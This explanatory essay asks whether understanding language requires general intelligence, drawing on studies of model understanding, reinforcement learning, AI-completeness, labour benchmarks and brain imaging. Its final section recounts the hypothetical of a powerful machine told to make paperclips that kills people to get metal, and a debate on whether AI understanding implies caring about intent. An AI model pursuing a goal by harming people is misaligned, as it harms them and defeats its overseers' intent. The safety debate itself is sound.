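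Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few well-chosen questions can reveal whether a person misunderstands a concept, because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. If a model can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, it can answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

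"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether an example fit the concept, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

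*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorize definitions without being able to apply them, and that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the same tasks to people. These are good objections to the claim that no human would make such a combination of mistakes. The critique also halves all the failure rates, which is right for the task of judging examples but wrong for the other two tasks, where the researchers hadn't doubled the rates.

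Another test checks whether a model contradicts itself, so it doesn't depend on what people would do. The researchers had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in under 2%. DeepSeek's R1, made from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 with much more reinforcement learning, contradicted itself less often than V3 but failed more of the editing tasks (52%, compared with 36%). Training a model to reason seems to have made its judgments more consistent without always making it better at using a concept. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

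### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI describes the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check that every step follows from earlier ones.

A model can't produce a proof like this by relying on word overlap and the presence of "not". Each step is a strict entailment, and Lean rejects the whole proof if a single step doesn't follow. The conjecture is also about every wave of a certain kind, so whatever Asher and colleagues' theorem shows about learning the word "every", a model can evidently still reason with it.

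Mathematics is a favourable case for learning from text, though. The meaning of a term like "function" lies almost entirely in what follows from what, and proofs don't depend on everyday knowledge, such as why councilmen refuse permits. If a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand tries, a checker can pick it out and the problem is solved, whereas someone who asks about the capital of Spain usually reads the first answer. A model can therefore produce very long chains of reasoning and still be unreliable on short ones.

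OpenAI's models also learn from images and reinforcement learning, so the proof doesn't show what text prediction can do by itself. Images are easier to rule out than reinforcement learning. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the text-only DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its strongest mode beat all earlier open models on tests of reasoning and matched the best closed models of the time on many of them. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports that an earlier DeepSeek model for mathematics reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university competition where the top human score was 90. DeepSeek's general models of that period were also text-only, so strong mathematical reasoning doesn't seem to require training on images.

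### What reinforcement learning adds

When a program checks a model's answers during reinforcement learning, it provides information about whether the model's own attempts worked, which the training text lacks. This feedback doesn't show the model what anything looks like.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, to a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. The training raised its score from 10% to 19% on 120 problems from a difficult American school competition. They then let the base model write the solutions and made small changes as it wrote.

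| Who writes the solution | Right on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The single word "Alright" produced about a third of the improvement. This makes sense for a model that continues text, since the text after "Alright" may well be someone working patiently through a problem. Using the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed produced 90% of the improvement.

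These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 decisions per solution, all at points where the base model would have done something else. Keeping "Alright" but using the base model's own first choice at those points gave a score of only 14.7%. The result therefore doesn't establish that the base model could already reason and needed only a small change.

Other studies test whether a base model can solve the same problems if it gets more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found more generally that base models could already produce the lines of reasoning they used after reinforcement learning.

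*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, and separated three ways of improving. A model can finish more often before it runs out of tokens, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that the earlier model never solved in eight complete attempts. If a model finishes 60% of its solutions and 80% of those are right, it scores 48%. Finishing 75% would raise its score to 60% with no improvement in its reasoning. Most of the gains came from finishing more often and being right more often when they finished. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points. But the starting models had already learned to reason at length from other models' solutions, so they weren't pure text predictors.

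By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained base model. The model then solved more problems, both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts, which the researchers take to mean it gained new abilities. This is weak evidence against the other studies, because 32 attempts may be too few to reveal everything a base model can do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a compromise, in which reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but may add new abilities on problems slightly too hard for it.

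Crediting a base model with every problem it solves at least once in many attempts is a generous measure of its ability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. It can produce the right reasoning, but it can't be relied on to draw the conclusion. When the reasoning is long, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If each step of a 50-step proof is right 90% of the time, the whole proof is right about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to about 60%. Most of the problems in these studies are far shorter than a research proof, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them how much reinforcement learning contributed to the result on local smoothing.

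Comparisons with base models may also overstate what text prediction alone can achieve. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found the cue "Alright" in Qwen3's training data, which suggests that the base model had already seen worked solutions in that style. If other models wrote those solutions after their own reinforcement learning, the base model learned from text that exists only because a checker had rewarded the models that wrote it. The 2025 study of trained and base models found that training on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model reasoning it couldn't produce before, but this doesn't show that text written by people would have been enough to produce that reasoning.

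## What would make semantics AI-hard

Researchers can test the claim that semantics is AI-hard by splitting it into two parts. The first is that any problem a general intelligence can solve can be restated as a question about what some text means. The second is that no system can master interpretation without general ability.

If people can restate every problem this way, a perfect interpreter could solve them all, so the part about systems would follow. But no program or person interprets perfectly, which raises the separate question of whether something could read roughly as well as people do and still be unable to do most of what they do.

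### A pronoun that depends on a proof

A reader may have to check mathematics to work out what "it" refers to in the sentence "The referee compared the proof with the counterexample and rejected it because it contained an error," when the proof and the supposed counterexample are both printed below. At least one of them must be wrong, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. If only one is wrong and the referee is competent, "it" refers to that one. Grammar doesn't help the reader identify it, because a proof and a counterexample can both contain errors.

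A similar trick works for any statement that is either true or false. For example, a passage might read, "Ada said that 221 is a prime number, and Ben said that it isn't. Whoever was right chose the restaurant." To work out that Ben chose the restaurant, a reader has to notice that 221 is 13 × 17. The claim could instead be about chemistry or tax law, and a program that always names the right person could settle that claim too. Longer answers take several such questions. Finding a six-digit number takes about 20, because each can halve the remaining possibilities.

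This recipe covers problems that have a definite answer and can be fully described in a text. It doesn't obviously cover keeping a small bakery in business for a year. Someone could ask each morning whether Ada or Ben is right about what the bakery should do next, but the text would have to include everything relevant about the bakery, and somebody else would have to collect that information.

In the sentence about the referee, the meaning of "it" also depends on what the writer had in mind. If the referee mistakenly rejected the proof and the writer believed the referee, "it" means the proof, even though the proof contains no error. Checking the mathematics is therefore good evidence about the pronoun only when the people involved got the mathematics right.

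### Worst cases and ordinary text

The recipe shows that some sentences are as hard to interpret as any problem of this kind, but it doesn't show that such sentences are common. If one sentence in 100,000 required expert reasoning, and a program misinterpreted those and no others, it would make no mistakes in about 19 out of 20 novels of 5,000 sentences each.

Human readers also fail on the hard sentences. Most people can't check a research proof, so they would say that the referee rejected one of the two and that they can't tell which. Nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand English. No human has comprehensive semantics if it requires the right answer every time. If it requires only what a competent reader can do, a program can also answer that it can't tell, and the sentence is no longer evidence that interpretation is as hard as mathematics.

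Another reply is that semantics only has to list the possible readings, and choosing between them takes general knowledge. Each "it" could refer to the proof or the counterexample, which gives four combinations. In the two sensible ones, the referee rejected either the proof for an error in the proof or the counterexample for an error in the counterexample.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It counts deriving meaning from words and their combinations as formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It counts general conceptual knowledge, which people also use to understand pictures, as part of functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world.

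The claim that semantics is AI-hard concerns comprehensive semantics, which includes choosing among a sentence's possible readings. "Semantics" can also reasonably mean just listing those readings, which probably isn't AI-hard. Listing them can also take general knowledge, though. A photographer might ask someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera", meaning to pose with one hand inside the coat. No dictionary lists that meaning, so a program has to know something about Napoleon and portraits to include it among the possible readings.

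### Attempts to define AI-completeness

Several computer scientists have tried to make the analogy with NP-completeness exact. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, starts from an imaginary function called a Human Oracle, which takes a string of text and returns a human answer. One version can do whatever at least one person can do, and another gives the average answer. A problem is an AI problem if the oracle can solve it. An AI problem is AI-complete if a fast procedure can convert every AI problem into it. A problem is AI-hard if a program that solved it would make some AI-complete problem quick to solve.

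Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete because a judge can pose any AI problem as a question. He argues that question answering is AI-complete too, because a machine could pass the test by sending each of the judge's remarks, along with the conversation so far, to a program that answers questions as well as people do. He then extends the argument to speech understanding, since text-to-speech software can read the questions aloud to a program that understands speech.

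The step to speech understanding in Yampolskiy's argument works only if the system that understands the speech also answers the question. So the argument shows that answering every question people can answer is as hard as any other problem they can solve in writing, which is close to true by definition. It doesn't show that understanding the questions is equally hard.

Yampolskiy also quotes Stuart Shapiro, who argued in 1992 that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system." The argument needs another premise, because a system can hold a great deal of knowledge without being intelligent, as Cyc did.

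In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed a definition of a hard AI problem for use in computer security. Roughly, a problem is hard if no current program solves it often enough and fast enough, and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find. So a problem stops being hard when somebody solves it. Winograd schemas would probably have counted as hard in 2011 but not ten years later.

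Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, instead include a person in the computation and classify problems by how much of the work the person has to do. For example, a program might read a novel with 4,000 pronouns and ask a person about the ones it can't resolve. If it asks about 400 this year and 40 next year, it has improved, even if one of those 40 depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics. This approach seems more useful for semantics because it can measure the difficulty of ordinary text as well as the worst case.

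Also in 2007, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, remarked on a mailing list that nobody had proved any problem to be AI-complete. As a candidate, he suggested the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is true under every interpretation of its terms. No computer program can do this for every sentence. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that McCarthy's problem looked AI-hard, but would be AI-complete only if people could compute things that no computer can. In another message titled *AI-completeness*, Chow (2007) added that a definition should account for time, since great novels and first-rate mathematics take years.

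### Why NP-hardness is a different claim

Researchers have proved some results about language, but these concern NP-hardness. In *Human Language Comprehension is NP-Complete* (1991), Eric Ristad proved that two models of the problem of determining what every pronoun in an utterance refers to are NP-hard. For example, a hearer of "Jocasta loved her son" might decide that "her" refers to Jocasta.

Working out who one pronoun refers to is easy, but the answer for one pronoun can limit the answers for others. In "He thanked him", the two pronouns can't refer to the same man. Suppose a story has three men and 20 pronouns, and many of its sentences prevent two pronouns from referring to the same man. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign the men to the pronouns. Finding an assignment that satisfies every sentence is the same task as colouring the points of a network with three colours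 so that no two connected points match, a standard NP-complete problem.

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves a similar result about instructions to an AI system. Each ambiguous term has two possible senses, and rules determine which senses can go together. For example, "helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests, "honest" means either avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. The rules are that a system that does what users ask must record conversations, and one that corrects misconceptions must put users' best interests first. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both rules. With 30 terms there are about a billion combinations. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the rules is NP-complete,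 and infers that a system that replies within seconds can't fully check its interpretation in the worst case.

These proofs are about how much computation a problem can require as it grows. They don't show that it requires intelligence. A very short program can solve any of Young's problems by trying every combination, given the senses, the rules and enough time. More time wouldn't help that program decide whether the councilmen or the women feared violence, because it lacks the relevant facts. As far as anyone knows, general intelligence doesn't get around NP-hardness either, so even a genius would need an impractical amount of time to solve a large enough problem of this kind.

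Ordinary texts rarely contain puzzles that large, and when readers interpret pronouns, they use the story to rule out most of the combinations before they think of them. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the broader point that results in complexity theory mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, so they have little practical bearing on what AI systems or people can do.

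### Reading the brief and doing the job

Recent models may interpret text well but lack general ability. Language models had nearly solved the original Winograd schemas by 2021, but in 2025 they could still do hardly any freelance work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for pay. The projects cover fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the version the professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. The agents got the same brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the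 projects, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 1.7%.

A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

One reading of these numbers is that interpretation came long before general ability, so semantics isn't AI-hard. The 2025 agents' failures fit this reading. Evaluators, who could find several faults in one deliverable, found poor quality in 46% of them, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Some agents handed in an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. They probably did not misunderstand "eight minutes". Others handed in pictures of a house that looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant watching a video or playing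 a game.

Long projects also magnify small weaknesses. If a project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets 96.4% of the steps right will finish about 2.5% of its projects, while one that gets 99.1% right will finish about 41%. An agent could improve that much by becoming slightly more careful, without understanding any brief better.

The other reading is that the models hadn't mastered interpretation. Winograd schemas are one sentence long and some can be solved with shortcuts, whereas a client's brief may depend on what architects normally include in a set of drawings. Mazeika and colleagues had no separate category for misunderstood briefs, so a misunderstanding would have been counted as poor or incomplete work. Some agents delivered floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, possibly because they misunderstood the sketches. Even in 2026, Claude Sonnet 5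 often answered "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. On this reading, understanding and general ability may have improved together between 2025 and 2026, as they should if semantics is AI-hard.

Researchers can't decide between the two from the scores alone. They could question each agent about the brief before it starts work, including things the client left unsaid, and put the same questions to freelancers. If the agents did as well as the freelancers on the questions but much worse on the projects, that would be good evidence against AI-hardness. The benchmark also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where misunderstandings may matter more.

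### Language and thought in the brain

Studies of people provide some evidence about whether language and general ability can exist separately. Mahowald and colleagues review brain-imaging studies of a network of regions, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, understand computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Strokes can destroy nearly all of a person's language, which is called global aphasia. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations.

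This shows that people can think without language, but AI-hardness is about whether something can understand language without being able to think. Cases of people who play chess after losing language are no evidence either way. The imaging studies are more relevant, because they suggest that the brain has machinery for language that does little else. Whether semantics is AI-hard then depends on how much understanding that machinery provides by itself.

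In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain's language network provides only shallow understanding. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, so it seems not to check sentences against knowledge of the world. Casto and colleagues write that "it only knows how people talk about them", where "them" refers to things in the world. They propose that deep understanding requires the brain to export information from the language network to regions that model minds, objects and places.

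The evidence for export is strongest for thinking about other people's minds. A region towards the back of the right hemisphere responds when people read about a character's beliefs, even if they aren't asked about the story. It also responds to silent films that require thinking about what the characters believe. The evidence is more limited for physical reasoning and places. Nobody knows whether the region that responds to faces also responds when someone reads a detailed description of a face in a novel. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no sign of export, and that activity in a region doesn't prove that the reader has understood.

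If they are right, the brain divides the work of understanding roughly where the reply about listing readings does. Shallow understanding doesn't need general intelligence, while deep understanding uses many of the abilities that people also use when no language is involved. That gives the AI-hardness claim some support, but the claim would require deep understanding to use all of those abilities. Following a story about a jealous neighbour, for example, requires understanding other minds but perhaps not being able to plan a year's work. A machine also doesn't have to divide the work as the brain does.

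Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division inside five language models. For each of ten tasks, five that depend on the rules of language and five on abilities such as reasoning or factual knowledge, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that can still do the task when activations everywhere else are replaced with those from a different input. The language circuits shared few parts with the reasoning and factual circuits, but they also shared few with one another, so the models had no single language network. But when they tried each circuit on the other tasks, language circuits did better on other language tasks than on tasks involving reasoning or facts. The separation in models is therefore partial at best. Hanna and colleagues add that the evidence from the brain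 is controversial, because critics think it relies too heavily on one kind of brain imaging.

### Whether an AI would understand its instructions in time

A dispute in AI safety also depended on whether understanding comes before general ability. In one story, somebody tells a very powerful machine to make paperclips, and it kills people to get more metal. A common objection to such stories was that a machine clever enough to do this would know that nobody had meant it to. Rob Bensinger answered in 2013 that knowing what people mean isn't the same as caring about it. The machine would pursue whatever goal its developers had given it, and they couldn't ask it to help choose that goal, because they had to choose before the machine existed.

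If understanding ordinary instructions requires general intelligence, the first machine that understands them may already be dangerous. If it doesn't, developers could use a weaker, safer system to work out what people want, and train or check a stronger system against its judgments.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had shown that the second possibility was real, because it could usually tell what people wanted and which outcomes they would object to, and it wasn't dangerous. He concluded that some earlier writers had overestimated how hard it would be to specify human values in a form a machine could use. Bensinger and others replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand people, and that the hard part was making it act on that understanding.

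GPT-4 is good evidence that a system can understand everyday instructions without general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about understanding instructions in situations that a much more powerful system might bring about. Nobody who asks for paperclips has thought about those situations, and working out what the request means in them could be as hard as finding the error in the referee's proof.
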